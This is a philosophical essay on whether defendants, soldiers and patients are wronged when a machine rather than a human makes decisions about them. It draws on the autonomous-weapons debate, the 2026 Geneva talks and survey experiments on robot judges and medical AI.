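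The Israeli legal theorists Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel defended the general idea in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013). Harel had argued in 2008, as Medina summarises it, that a private guard, unlike a public one, is morally required to judge for himself whether it is right to deprive a prisoner of freedom, so the prisoner is subject to a private person's opinion of what he deserves. Dorfman and Harel add that punishment must be an act of the state, which requires those who inflict it to defer to the state's judgement about what to do. They can defer in the right way only if they belong to a practice that elected officials continue to guide and correct, and a contract with a company breaks that connection. On this view, even if a private guard does exactly what a public guard would do, his use of force does not count as punishment by the state.

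Medina would have preferred the court to reach the same result by different reasoning, and doubts that the distinction between private and public matters so much. The public decides how long people go to prison and what the rules are, and this shapes what punishment means far more than who employs the guards. The law required the company's staff to respect prisoners' rights and serve the public interest, and public guards also work for a wage and hope for promotion. Medina concludes that a prison might be private enough to degrade its inmates, but finds it implausible that every privately run prison is.

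Medina also asks who has a complaint against a private prison. People have an interest in their status as well as in what happens to them, which is why a kick is worse than an accidental stumble that hurts as much. If a private prison treated inmates as mere means to a profit, Medina would accept that it violated their rights. But whether the state keeps its side of the social contract concerns every citizen, and prisoners have no special claim on that point. He would have based the ruling on a constitutional rule against giving away the state's core powers. Susienka has to answer the same question about the sentencing machine, since a bad way to run a court could wrong the whole public without wronging the defendant in particular.

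The Israeli ruling shows that a supreme court can find a wrong in who exercises a power, even when everything else is equal. The same court might not find one in the second courtroom. A sentencing machine owned by the ministry of justice would not profit from the defendant's imprisonment, so Beinisch's objection would not apply. Dorfman and Harel's argument might even seem to support using the machine, because they want guards who set their own opinions aside, and a machine could do that more completely than any civil servant.

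That would confuse the guard's job with the judge's. A guard can properly defer to the court on the twelve-year sentence because the court has already settled it. The judge can't defer in the same way, because there is no public judgement to carry out until she chooses a sentence.

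## Is someone wronged by being killed in war without a human decision?

Nobody tries enemy soldiers before shooting at them, so a soldier can't leave it to a court to decide what they deserve, as a prison guard can. The laws of war let soldiers kill enemies who have done nothing wrong, who are asleep, or who never wanted to fight, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier who dies in a lawful attack therefore has no legal complaint. If he has a moral complaint when a machine selects him as a target, it must be about who or what made the choice. This is partly why philosophers have tested the claim that dignity requires a human decision more thoroughly on weapons than on courts or hospitals.

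Armed forces have practical reasons to want autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, a submarine has to stay out of contact to avoid detection, and air combat may leave only seconds to react. If a person had to approve each attack, the weapons would lose most of these advantages.

Suppose an officer has to stop enemy troops from crossing a river at night. She could order a strike on a soldier she sees through a drone's camera, have her artillery shell the crossing, or launch a machine that will stay above the crossing for two hours and attack any enemy soldier it finds there. Whichever she chooses, the same nineteen-year-old conscript dies, equally quickly. The equal-accuracy assumption means the machine distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and detects a raised white flag, as reliably as she would.

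### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called killing without a human decision "death by algorithm" and complained that it treats people like "pests or objects". Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes this complaint in a personal post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, in which she criticises such arguments.

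Heyns also applied the argument to policing, where it is easier to accept. A suspect in the street keeps his full right to life unless he threatens someone, so the police have to judge what he is doing. The conscript is a lawful target simply because he is an enemy soldier. If he also has a claim to somebody's judgement, he must keep that claim even though he may lawfully be killed.

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, whom Pop also quotes, think that people killed without a human decision are wronged. They accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but hold that programming a robot to kill treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". Nobody intends a factory press to crush a worker, but whoever programs the weapon intends it to kill people and leaves it to the machine to select them. This explains why the killing is worse than an accident, but the intention to kill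 doesn't set the robot apart from a mine, which a soldier also buries to kill somebody.

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues from the nature of law. In a passage that Skerker and colleagues quote, he says due process includes a right to "make an appeal to informed human rationality and understanding". This is close to Tasioulas's idea of an answerable judge. But the conscript gets no hearing, whichever weapon the officer uses. The closest he has to an appeal is surrender, which we have assumed the machine would recognise.

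The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, discussed the question with independent experts in August 2017. Its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) concluded that humans must keep control over weapons and the use of force, both to comply with the law and to satisfy ethical concerns. According to a summary by L'Osservatorio, an Italian research centre, this control is meant to safeguard human agency and dignity, ensure accountability, and assign moral responsibility.

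Another ICRC paper, reproduced on the human rights site Derechos, separates the organisation's worries more clearly. Autonomous weapons may have unpredictable consequences for civilians, the law requires combatants to make judgements that depend on the circumstances of each attack, and the ICRC thinks human agency in decisions to use force is necessary to uphold moral responsibility and dignity. Only the last worry clearly still applies under the equal-accuracy assumption. It does not settle how much a human has to decide, and the ICRC has urged governments to work out what human control would involve in practice. The officer who orders a barrage exercises some agency over the conscript's death, and so, it seems, does the officer who launches the machine.

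### Killing as a relation between persons

In 2016, the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre" to explain what might be missing when a machine kills without a human decision. Nagel thought that people must treat one another as persons even while trying to kill one another, so an attacker has to respond to something about the person attacked. A soldier does this when he shoots someone for being an enemy combatant, or holds fire on seeing a farmer. Sparrow infers that lawful killing depends on a relationship between the killer and the killed. In a passage that Skerker and colleagues quote, he says that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in some fundamental sense "there is no one who decides" whether the target lives or dies.

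Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer. If the robot isn't a moral agent, it may be more natural to call it a tool, in which case the relationship is between the conscript and the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know who the conscript is. But an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away doesn't know who is there either, and when a soldier lays a mine, it is still undetermined who will step on it. Sparrow accepts that if those soldiers can stand in a relationship of respect to their victims, so can the officer who launches a robot. He adds that the comparison may only make people more uncomfortable about mines and missiles.

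Sparrow's solution is that convention partly determines what counts as respect. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although the corpse feels nothing. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead varies much less. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone now expresses a similar contempt, and cites an opinion survey that found strong hostility to the idea. He believes this is enough to justify a treaty against such weapons, though he admits that it makes the case weaker than many of their critics would like.

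This would explain how the machine could show the conscript disrespect without giving him a worse death. But if the wrong depends on what people think the weapon expresses, the wrong could disappear as people get used to the weapon. Skerker and colleagues are reluctant to rely so heavily on opinion surveys. They observe that the weapons usually considered evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to the people they hit, while an autonomous weapon need not be. Sparrow's example of the corpse is a problem for this argument, since nobody can be cruel to a corpse.

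They also think that Sparrow misses the point of Nagel's essay, which they take to be more concerned with *why* someone becomes a target than with who selects him. An attack respects a man if it targets him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, and disrespects him if it targets him for his ethnicity or location. A sophisticated machine could apply that distinction. By this standard the barrage is more disrespectful than the machine, because shells kill whoever happens to be at the crossing. The conscript could complain about either, since he didn't choose to become a soldier.

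### Does dignity pick out these weapons?

Pop asks what makes autonomous weapons worse for human dignity than other weapons, and finds no satisfactory answer. If people have dignity because they can make their own choices, killing them destroys that ability whatever the weapon. Pop also considers the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's account, on which dignity is the high rank that nobles once had and that modern societies extend to everyone. Being killed by something of lower rank might then be an insult. But Pop points out that animals and viruses also kill people, and it would be odd to say that they violate anyone's dignity. Defenders of the rank account would also have to explain, without just favouring their own species, why an intelligent machine must rank below a human being. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher also doubts that dignity explains the wrong, since it makes little difference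 to the person under attack whether the weapon has a human operator.

A virus that spreads by itself insults nobody, but a general who released one would have done something to the people it killed. The conscript's complaint is likewise against the officer who sent the machine, so the point about viruses isn't decisive.

Pop's objection to the value account is more serious. It assumes, though, that people violate dignity only by damaging whatever gives someone dignity, but recognition respect concerns how people deliberate. The drone strike and the machine both end the conscript's choices, yet somebody may have given his life its proper weight in one case and nobody in the other. Pop doesn't consider this possibility, perhaps because, as she says, campaigners seldom explain what they mean by dignity. She advises against using the word in this debate until people agree on a meaning.

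If an officer can respect men she cannot see when she orders an artillery barrage, it is hard to deny that she can also respect them when she launches an autonomous weapon. If she can't, armies have been wronging one another's soldiers in this way for as long as they have had long-range guns. Some opponents of autonomous weapons might accept this, but they would then be objecting to much of modern warfare.

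Amanda Sharkey, who writes about robot ethics, concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies can too. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone, and to argue also from the laws of war, the need for human control and the danger of making wars more likely. This is sensible advice for a campaign, but it doesn't help the conscript if his only complaint is that no human decided to kill him.

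### What soldiers give up to one another

Skerker and colleagues look for a difference between the machine and the shell by asking what makes it permissible for soldiers to kill one another. They start from the traditional view that ordinary soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill and the same liability to be killed, which philosophers call the *moral equality of combatants*. People normally have a claim against anyone who tries to kill them, so if soldiers may kill one another, their claims must have changed in some way.

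In a reasonably just state, people have a duty to support the institutions that protect their neighbours. Part of that duty is to give up certain claims against police officers who follow the rules, since the police couldn't otherwise investigate anyone. An officer who lawfully arrests a woman on suspicion therefore doesn't wrong her, even if she turns out to be innocent. Similarly, someone who enlists gives up his claim against attack by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and they give up the same claim against him. Taking on the role is enough to give up the claim, even if nobody says so.

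Skerker and colleagues then argue that people can give up such a claim only to someone capable of having duties. That person must be able to recognise other people's rights, restrain herself out of respect for them, and judge whether to use her own. For example, a landlord may be entitled to evict a tenant who is behind with the rent but choose to wait because the tenant is seriously ill. Skerker and colleagues think a combatant must also appreciate the value of a human life, which requires having a life that matters to her and knowing that it will end. They don't find it credible that a machine could have this appreciation. Even a sociopath, they say, values his own life, though he can't extend that concern to anybody else.

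On this view, the officer cannot pass her permission to kill on to the machine, just as an accountant whose client lets him read her financial papers cannot send them to another firm. The machine also cannot receive the permission, just as an executive's seven-year-old daughter cannot take over his negotiation. If the officer launches the machine anyway, she breaks the arrangement between the two armies, and the soldiers it attacks can reasonably resent her.

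A shell is different because a gunner chooses its target. A missile officer on a submarine also chooses, and he can think hard about what he is doing even though he will never see the result. He doesn't need to know his target's life story, but he has to know that the target is a human being with the same basic moral value as himself.

The philosopher Michael Robillard denies that autonomous weapons decide anything. In his view, they carry out conditional orders that their designers wrote in advance, so the designers are responsible for the deaths. Skerker and colleagues answer that soldiers have a reciprocal relationship with the people who use weapons against them, not with the designers. If designers were part of this relationship, enemy soldiers could permissibly kill a retired engineer for helping to design an aircraft thirty years earlier.

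This is the most developed attempt to distinguish the machine from the shell, but the accountant comparison is less helpful than it looks. The client would probably not mind if her accountant ran her papers through tax software. The two sides disagree about whether the machine above the river is more like another firm or more like the software.

Skerker and colleagues also grant that a weapon too simple to follow the rules of war is only a means by which someone kills. This presumably includes mines. The conscript then has no complaint of this kind if he steps on a mine that would have killed a child just as readily, but he does have one if a machine first checks that he is a soldier and that he isn't surrendering. Mines are objectionable for other reasons, but it is strange that more care in choosing targets should create a new wrong.

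A further problem comes from their claim that the rules of war benefit soldiers on both sides, by letting them do their jobs while sparing them needless suffering. If machines were better than frightened young men at sparing the wounded, soldiers might sensibly choose rules that let both armies use the machines. They could give permission to the officer rather than the machine, and let her use the machine within limits.

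Even if the argument succeeds, it gives soldiers less than Susienka would want. Skerker and colleagues require only the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not the soldier who kills exercises it. A bored gunner who could have thought about the men at the crossing, and never did, has still kept to the arrangement. So under this argument, a soldier is entitled only to a killer capable of owning the decision. As it stands, the argument also covers only volunteers, since Skerker and colleagues set aside the more complicated case of conscripts. They take no position on whether the wrong outweighs better results, and one of the three admits to finding being killed by a robot no worse than being killed by a terrorist.

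### Does the officer own the deaths?

If the officer watches the conscript through the drone's camera and orders the strike, she can own his death much as a judge owns a sentence. Her judgement settles whether this man dies. The law would let her kill him while he sat on the bank washing his feet, but, like the landlord, she could choose not to use her right.

When the officer orders the barrage, she can't think about the conscript in particular. She knows only that perhaps thirty men are at the crossing and that most are probably young. She therefore doesn't fully own the decision to kill him under the working definition given earlier, which requires the decider to understand what the decision will mean for this person. But she has less to find out than the judge does. The judge has to know about the defendant's daughter because a child can properly affect a sentence, whereas the conscript's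 family has no bearing on whether he is a lawful target. The officer can still understand that each man's life is as important to him as hers is to her, and count that against firing, which is probably as much ownership as is possible in battle.

The machine that spends two hours above the same crossing leaves her in nearly the same position. She has chosen the place, the time and the kind of person it will attack, and she knows roughly how many people are likely to die. If the conscript's mother asked years later why he was killed, she could truthfully give her own reason for the attack, which was that he was crossing a river her side had to hold.

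Now suppose she sends the machine to patrol a whole province for three months, and it learns from experience which people to treat as fighters. On the eightieth day it kills a man carrying a radio. She may not know why it chose him, or even that it attacked anyone that day. She can tell the man's mother why she launched it, but that answer would be what Tasioulas calls distal.

Her ownership therefore shrinks as the area, the time and the machine's discretion grow. This suggests that classing weapons as autonomous or ordinary is a poor way to tell whether anyone owns the deaths they cause. A mine is a very simple device, but when one kills somebody thirty years after the war ended, hardly anyone could be said to own that death. If she releases a sophisticated machine over one crossing for two hours, she may own the deaths about as fully as a gunner does. Sparrow's worry that no one decides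 is then justified for some uses of autonomous weapons and for some much older weapons.

### From the river to the courtroom

An enemy soldier's claim to a human decision supports the same claim for a defendant or a patient only if they share the soldier's reason for complaint. The inference is tempting because a soldier owes his enemy very little. He doesn't have to hear him out or give him reasons, whereas a judge has a duty to do both, and a doctor has a duty to care for her patient.

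Skerker and colleagues' argument might also apply to courts, because they model soldiers on the police. If citizens also give up a claim against imprisonment, and can give it up only to officials capable of having duties, then they have not permitted a sentencing machine to imprison them. The state would presumably answer that its officials do the imprisoning and only use the machine as a tool, which raises the same dispute as before.

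The argument applies less readily to medicine. A patient consents to her own treatment, and letting her doctor follow a machine's choice is compatible with the argument. An insurer that refuses to pay for a patient's transplant does nothing to her body that would require her permission. If she is entitled to a human decision, it must be because of what the insurer owes her or because it is passing judgement on her case.

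Conversely, a machine could wrong a defendant by sentencing him even if it would not have wronged the conscript by killing him. The strongest objection to the conscript's complaint is the comparison with artillery, which has no close parallel in court, where nobody sentences thirty unseen people at once. A mandatory sentence comes nearest, but even then a court has first tried the person who will serve it. Susienka's argument also seemed more plausible for decisions that pass judgement on someone, as a sentence does and the officer's decision about the conscript does not.

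### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026, at a review conference in Geneva, they agreed that a group of government experts should draft an international instrument on these weapons in 2027 and 2028. They left the decision on whether it will be legally binding until after the drafting.

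The conference could act only by consensus, so a few states could prevent anything stronger. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the majority in favour of a binding instrument at 98 states. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Brazil and Mexico were among seven states that led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, says in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate".

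*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the result "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating a binding agreement at once, and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

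Thöni expects the experts to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. They could do much of this without settling whether a machine violates the dignity of the soldiers it kills. Limiting how far a weapon may travel, or how long it may operate, would make its effects on civilians easier to foresee, and governments could adopt such a limit for that reason alone. The limit would also make it easier for the officer who launches the weapon to own the decision.

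## Do human deciders treat people with more dignity than machines do?

The sentencing machine compares badly with a judge who reads the whole file and thinks about the defendant's daughter, but many people never get that much attention from the person deciding their case. Suppose a woman applies to a housing office for help with her rent. She waits two hours, and then an official spends four minutes on her application, reads her debts aloud where the queue can hear, and refuses her in a tone that suggests she should have managed her money better. A machine could have refused her in private, without forming any opinion of her.

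People who argue that dignity requires a human decider assume that humans respect persons more than machines do. Huq questioned in 2020 whether this assumption was justified. He was thinking of systems that process people in large numbers, such as welfare and criminal justice, where a powerful stranger may judge someone in minutes, expose their flaws in public and take a dislike to them, perhaps out of prejudice. He concluded that people might often keep their sense of standing better if no human scrutinised them.

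The housing office could fix some of this without a machine by giving the official a closed room and half an hour for each applicant. If it can't afford that, the woman's choice is between the machine and four minutes with the official, and the arguments for a human decision give her little reason to choose the official. He hasn't tried to understand what losing her flat would mean to her, so he doesn't own the decision any more than the machine does.

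His contempt is harder to fix. It hurts because he is a person whose opinion of her matters, and his respect would have mattered for the same reason. Like a defendant who has met contemptuous judges, she may sensibly prefer a decider that can show her neither respect nor contempt. Huq's objection therefore shows that an office can't provide respect just by employing a human, but it doesn't show that a good human decider has nothing special to offer.

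Huq also doubted that taking part in a decision matters for its own sake. American criminal defendants may represent themselves even if this gets them no better result, which seems to be evidence that taking part does matter in itself. But most defendants use the same constitutional right to choose a lawyer to speak for them, and Huq inferred that the law protects people's choice of a representative more than their personal involvement. This is a reasonable point about who speaks in court, but it has less bearing on who listens, because a defendant who speaks through a lawyer may still want a person to hear the case.

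Huq also did not think that meeting people's wish to understand a decision requires a human. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal trial as baffling as an algorithm, and a second machine may explain the first one's output better than any official could. In his view, only a "raw and unreasoned need for a human interlocutor" remains. He compared this need to an aesthetic preference, and thought that what seems dehumanising today might seem ordinary to the next generation. Tasioulas would reply that the defendant has a reason for wanting a human, which is to have someone who can answer for the decision.

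In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq examined four kinds of justification for such a right and found that none of them supports it in general. He preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Susienka lists him, alongside Tasioulas, as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but this is a misreading that the article's title makes easy.

His objection depends on how people experience the two kinds of decider, and researchers have been collecting evidence about that since before he wrote.

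### Rating a robot judge

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia describe two experiments using short stories about a man named John Smith, who always loses his case. For the first, in September 2020, they recruited a sample of 1,710 people chosen to match the American population. In some versions John is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, in others he is denied bail on a drugs charge, and in others he gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter because a bank teller had a fatal heart attack while he was robbing her. The decision is made by either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

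Participants then rated how fair the procedure was, from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. In the second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the difference was 0.58. A hearing and easily understood reasoning each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points, and the increases were about the same for the algorithm and the human. An algorithmic procedure with both features therefore scored about as well as a human judge's procedure with neither.

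The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato once speculated that people might find the law more impartial if computers replaced judges. The results count against his suggestion, but they don't clearly support Susienka either. If people rated the algorithm lower because nobody had given John's life its proper weight, they should have objected to it much more in the manslaughter case than in the camera case. The estimated difference was slightly in that direction, but well within the range of chance.

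The researchers estimated that 29 per cent of the gap came from a belief that the algorithm was less accurate, and 27 per cent from a belief that it was less thorough. Another 12 per cent came from doubts that it understood John's point of view, and only 2 per cent from a feeling that he'd had less chance to put his case. These estimates depend on a statistical assumption that the researchers call strong and impossible to verify. Still, they suggest that it is hard to build the equal-accuracy assumption into an experiment. People read that the algorithm predicted "to a very high degree of accuracy", the same words used for the judge, but still expected it to make more mistakes. More than half of the gap may therefore reflect ordinary worries about whether the machine would get the case right. The remaining 30 per cent or so could include something like Susienka's complaint, or simply the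 strangeness of a robot judge.

Later work has confirmed the gap and found simple ways to reduce it. *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach) found that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) also tested a human who looks at an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, people again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. Overall, they rated the human with an algorithm as no less fair than the human alone, even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation.

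### Being treated as an object

Other researchers have asked more directly about dignity, which is distinct from fairness. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three studies of how people judge algorithmic decisions across different situations and styles of explanation. Participants' concerns included arbitrariness, indignity, and generalising about a person from other people's data. The last concern is similar to Susienka's objection to getting a report on "people like me". No style of explanation was clearly best, which suggests that better explanations may not remove such concerns.

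Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, asked 478 North Americans to imagine themselves as patients. In one story, the participant has trouble seeing, and either a health professional or an "AI healthcare app" examines a scan of their eyes and decides whether they have a serious eye disease. Other stories concern anxiety, skin cancer, and who gets a scarce kidney or ventilator. Each participant read two or three stories, which gave 1,191 responses. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated how respectfully the decider had treated them (for example, whether it had treated them with dignity) and how far it had dehumanised them (for example, by treating them as an object).

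| What happened to the patient | Respect: human | Respect: AI | Dehumanised: human | Dehumanised: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got a diagnosis | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| Got no diagnosis | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Got the kidney or ventilator | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Did not get it | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

When the outcome was the same, people felt more dehumanised by the AI than by a human in every row. They also felt that the AI showed them less respect, though for kidneys and ventilators that difference was small enough to be due to chance. People who got the kidney or ventilator from the AI felt more dehumanised, on average, than people whom a human had refused, yet they gave the AI a higher score for respect than the refused people gave the human. They may have judged respect partly by whether they got what they needed. Susienka's complaint is closer to dehumanisation,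 or being treated as an object, and on that measure a good result did not make up for the absence of a human.

This is some of the best evidence for Susienka's view of how people feel, but it has two weaknesses. First, participants weren't told, in the eye-scan story for example, that the app was as accurate as the professional, and they trusted the AI less, so they may have felt like objects partly because they expected careless treatment. Second, participants who agreed that an app treated them as an object may have been complaining, or only describing what apps do.

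Formosa and colleagues cite research that addresses the first weakness. Yokoi and colleagues (2021) found that people were reluctant to trust an AI with diagnoses and prescriptions even if it performed as well as a human doctor. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also held accuracy equal, but compared kinds of AI with one another. They described three systems to 150 Americans: one that could not accurately explain how it reached its decisions, one that explained an alien way of reasoning, and one that explained reasoning designed to resemble a thoughtful person's. Most people preferred the humanlike system for deciding on bail, allocating medical resources and choosing military targets, among other things. Many had no preference when the task was forecasting the weather.

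Most of these people therefore don't apply Volokh's motto, that only the result matters, to bail. But a machine could still give them what they asked for. The survey didn't include a human decider as an option, and it mostly treated respondents as users of the AI, so it can't show what a defendant would want from the court that decides his case.

### People who would rather face the machine

In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing money, over 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to make the decision. Worry about human bias did not explain the choice, though the researchers had expected that it might. Yet participants rated the decisions made by humans more highly. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they stood to get and on what they thought was fair. People's choice of decider may be a poor guide to how they will feel about its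 decisions.

Distrust of human motives played a larger part in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026). Across five studies, consumers rated AI above humans at enforcing moral rules that someone else had already settled, such as a company's ban on buying from suppliers that use forced labour, because they thought a machine would have no ulterior motives. That makes sense when the rules already fix the answer and the main danger is that somebody will bend them. It may apply to the woman at the housing office, if the rules specify exactly who qualifies, but not to the defendant, because the law leaves the length of his sentence open.

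Black Americans in one study still saw human courts as fairer than robot courts, though by a significantly smaller margin than white participants did, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice for a seminar on research that Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues published in 2026. If bad treatment by humans leads people to prefer machines, one might have expected the margin to reverse. The published article adds that a human reviewer closed the gap completely for white participants and for conservatives, but only partly for Black liberals. Perhaps people who expect less from human judges mind less when a machine replaces one and are less reassured when a human checks the machine, but this is a guess, and people's politics may explain as much as their experience of the courts.

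Someone can also distrust both human and machine deciders. A feature in The Nation (2026) describes American courts as putting even Black murder victims on trial so that their white killers can go free. Its writer, who wouldn't wish "justice-while-Black" on an enemy, also criticizes AI as a tool "widely promoted by rich white people". For someone in that position, a machine offers no escape from the people who run the courts, because the same sort of people will choose and install it.

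The offenders Mandeep Dhami worked with had also experienced human justice, and Dhami reports that they still preferred a human judge. This is one psychologist's testimony and can't replace a survey, but it concerns people whom judges have sentenced, whereas the participants in the court experiments read about John Smith. None of this research identifies a group that prefers the machine because human deciders have treated it badly. Huq's point that a human hearing can humiliate people doesn't depend on finding such a group, since someone can find a hearing degrading and still want a better human hearing.

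### Feeling respected and being respected

Suppose the judge in the twelve-year case secretly lets a machine choose the sentence, then reads it out gravely, looking the defendant in the eye. The defendant leaves wrongly believing that somebody has thought hard about his life. Or suppose she spends a week on the sentence, but he feels insulted because a false rumour convinces him that it came from a machine. In both cases, a researcher who interviewed him would record the opposite of what had happened.

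Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia accept that a procedure may be unfair even if people believe it is fair. They still think that litigants' satisfaction has some value, and that people may be less inclined to obey the law if they think its judges are unfair. These are good reasons for a government to care about the surveys, but they concern public satisfaction and public order. A perfectly satisfied defendant could still have a complaint about his dignity, as the Israeli Supreme Court held of inmates in the private prison.

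In the 2026 experiments, a reviewer's glance at a recommendation was enough to make the procedure seem as fair as a fully human one to most participants, even though such a reviewer hardly owns the decision. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token reviewer makes a bad algorithm look legitimate. Their finding is also a problem for anyone who cites the gap as support for Susienka. If people's dislike of robot judges is evidence that defendants are owed a human who owns the decision, then people's contentment with a token human is evidence that defendants are owed much less.

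Susienka has a reason not to use surveys as evidence anyway. Susienka relies partly on John Harris's attack on the *Moral Machine Experiment*, which collected public opinion about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Harris replied that a preference for killing one person rather than another doesn't become moral because millions of people share it. By the same reasoning, a widespread preference for human judges doesn't establish a right to them.

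But Susienka can't ignore public attitudes altogether. On this account, treatment can degrade people by *signalling* a failure to take their dignity seriously, and what a signal means depends partly on how people understand it. In some countries it is rude to point the sole of your shoe at somebody, but visitors who do so insult that person only if they know the custom and do it anyway. Similarly, if most citizens took machine sentencing to mean that the defendant wasn't worth a judge's time, officials who knew this and introduced it to save money would be showing contempt for defendants, whatever the machine could do.

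Surveys are the right way to find out whether people feel insulted when a machine decides, and so far they suggest that people feel only mildly slighted. In the bail experiment, the algorithm's average fairness rating stayed slightly above the midpoint of the scale, whether or not John had a hearing. In the medical stories, people's agreement that the AI had dehumanised them was only a little above the midpoint. People rarely react so calmly to an open insult. However, nobody in these experiments faced prison, and questions about fairness or health apps may not capture everything a real defendant would feel.

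### Could people get used to it?

Huq predicted that the discomfort might fade. The gap persisted in the experiments published in July 2026, but six years is too short to test a claim about the next generation. The more interesting question is what would follow if he is right, and by 2060 people mind being sentenced by a machine no more than they now mind using a cash machine.

If machine sentencing is wrong only because it conveys disrespect, it would stop being wrong once people no longer saw it as disrespectful. Sparrow's argument implies the same for autonomous weapons. The duty to show respect could remain even if the ways of showing it changed. In many places, men no longer take off their hats to show respect, and nobody thinks they are wronging the people they meet.

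People also get used to treatment that was disrespectful all along. In a country where husbands signed every contract on their wives' behalf, a woman who grew up with the custom might find it natural, even courteous. It would still treat her judgement as worthless. Her getting used to it wouldn't remove the main objection, which is that someone else makes decisions that ought to be hers, whatever the custom conveys.

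One can test the defendant's complaint in the same way, by asking what would be left of it if everyone stopped minding machine sentencing. The insult and any hurt feelings would be gone, but it would still be true that nobody had considered whether he, in particular, should lose twelve years of his life. Whether that wrongs him depends on arguments that don't appeal to feelings, such as the one from reciprocity between the state and its citizens. If that argument works, he has a complaint in 2060 even if he never thinks to make it. If it fails, he has a complaint only while people see machine sentencing as a slight, and a government could remove it by getting the public used to the practice.

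## Is it good for people to carry the weight of such decisions?

Susienka's second argument is that judges and doctors who hand their hardest decisions to machines degrade their own dignity, and that a society that does this routinely weakens its democracy. Susienka would therefore still object to machine sentencing even if, by 2060, nobody minded it and every argument on the defendant's behalf had failed. Other philosophers think that some of these decisions are a burden nobody should have to bear, and that machines could relieve people of it.

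### Losing the habit of deciding

Susienka follows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in thinking that a life worthy of human dignity lets people develop central human abilities. Moral judgement is presumably one of these, and it takes practice. A judge who has sentenced people for twenty years has had many chances to notice when a rule produces an unjust result. If she had spent those years reading out sentences chosen by a machine, she would have had little practice in moral judgement.

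Her practice may also help people she never meets. Susienka argues that having to apply a law to one person after another keeps open the question of whether it is a good law. This argument still applies if we assume that machines and judges are equally accurate, because that assumption concerns only sentences under the current law. If the eight-year minimum for serious assault is too harsh, a judge might start to protest after imposing it ten times, whereas a machine could apply it correctly ten thousand times without anyone being troubled. Susienka mentions people who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required Americans to help return people who had escaped slavery, and juries that acquit because they reject the law.

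Judges have also applied cruel laws for decades without protest, and people might notice a harsh law sooner from a court's published figures than from any judge's impressions. But someone has to look at the figures and care about what they show, and people who have never had to sentence anyone may find it harder to imagine what the figures mean.

Susienka takes the wider argument from the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy requires "the participation of every mature human being in formation of the values" by which people live together. Dewey thought people needed to take part for their own development as well as for the general good. He thought that people who feel shut out lose "effective responsibility", the sense that their society is partly their own doing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* explains, he rejected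 Henry Maine's view of democracy as rule by an ignorant majority, because he cared about how the majority came to its view. In his essay "Creative Democracy", Dewey called democracy a way of life that depends on "a working faith in the possibilities of human nature".

Susienka fears that AI could erode this faith. If a system worked out from people's data what they wanted and acted for them, they might stop thinking that anything depended on them. In a 2021 poll that Susienka cites, over half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. Susienka suspects that mistrust between people is part of the reason, and thinks that handing more decisions to machines would mean giving up on rebuilding trust.

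Most people never sentence a defendant or refuse to pay for a transplant, so a dignified life can hardly require making such decisions. Dewey's point about participation works less well against a community that debates machine sentencing thoroughly, votes for it and keeps the decision under review, since its members have participated. It applies better to a court that quietly adopts the machine to save money. Even in the careful community, though, relying on AI gives institutions less reason to hire and train people, as Susienka points out, and after thirty years there might be nobody left with enough experience of sentencing to review the machine's work.

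### The dignity of the living

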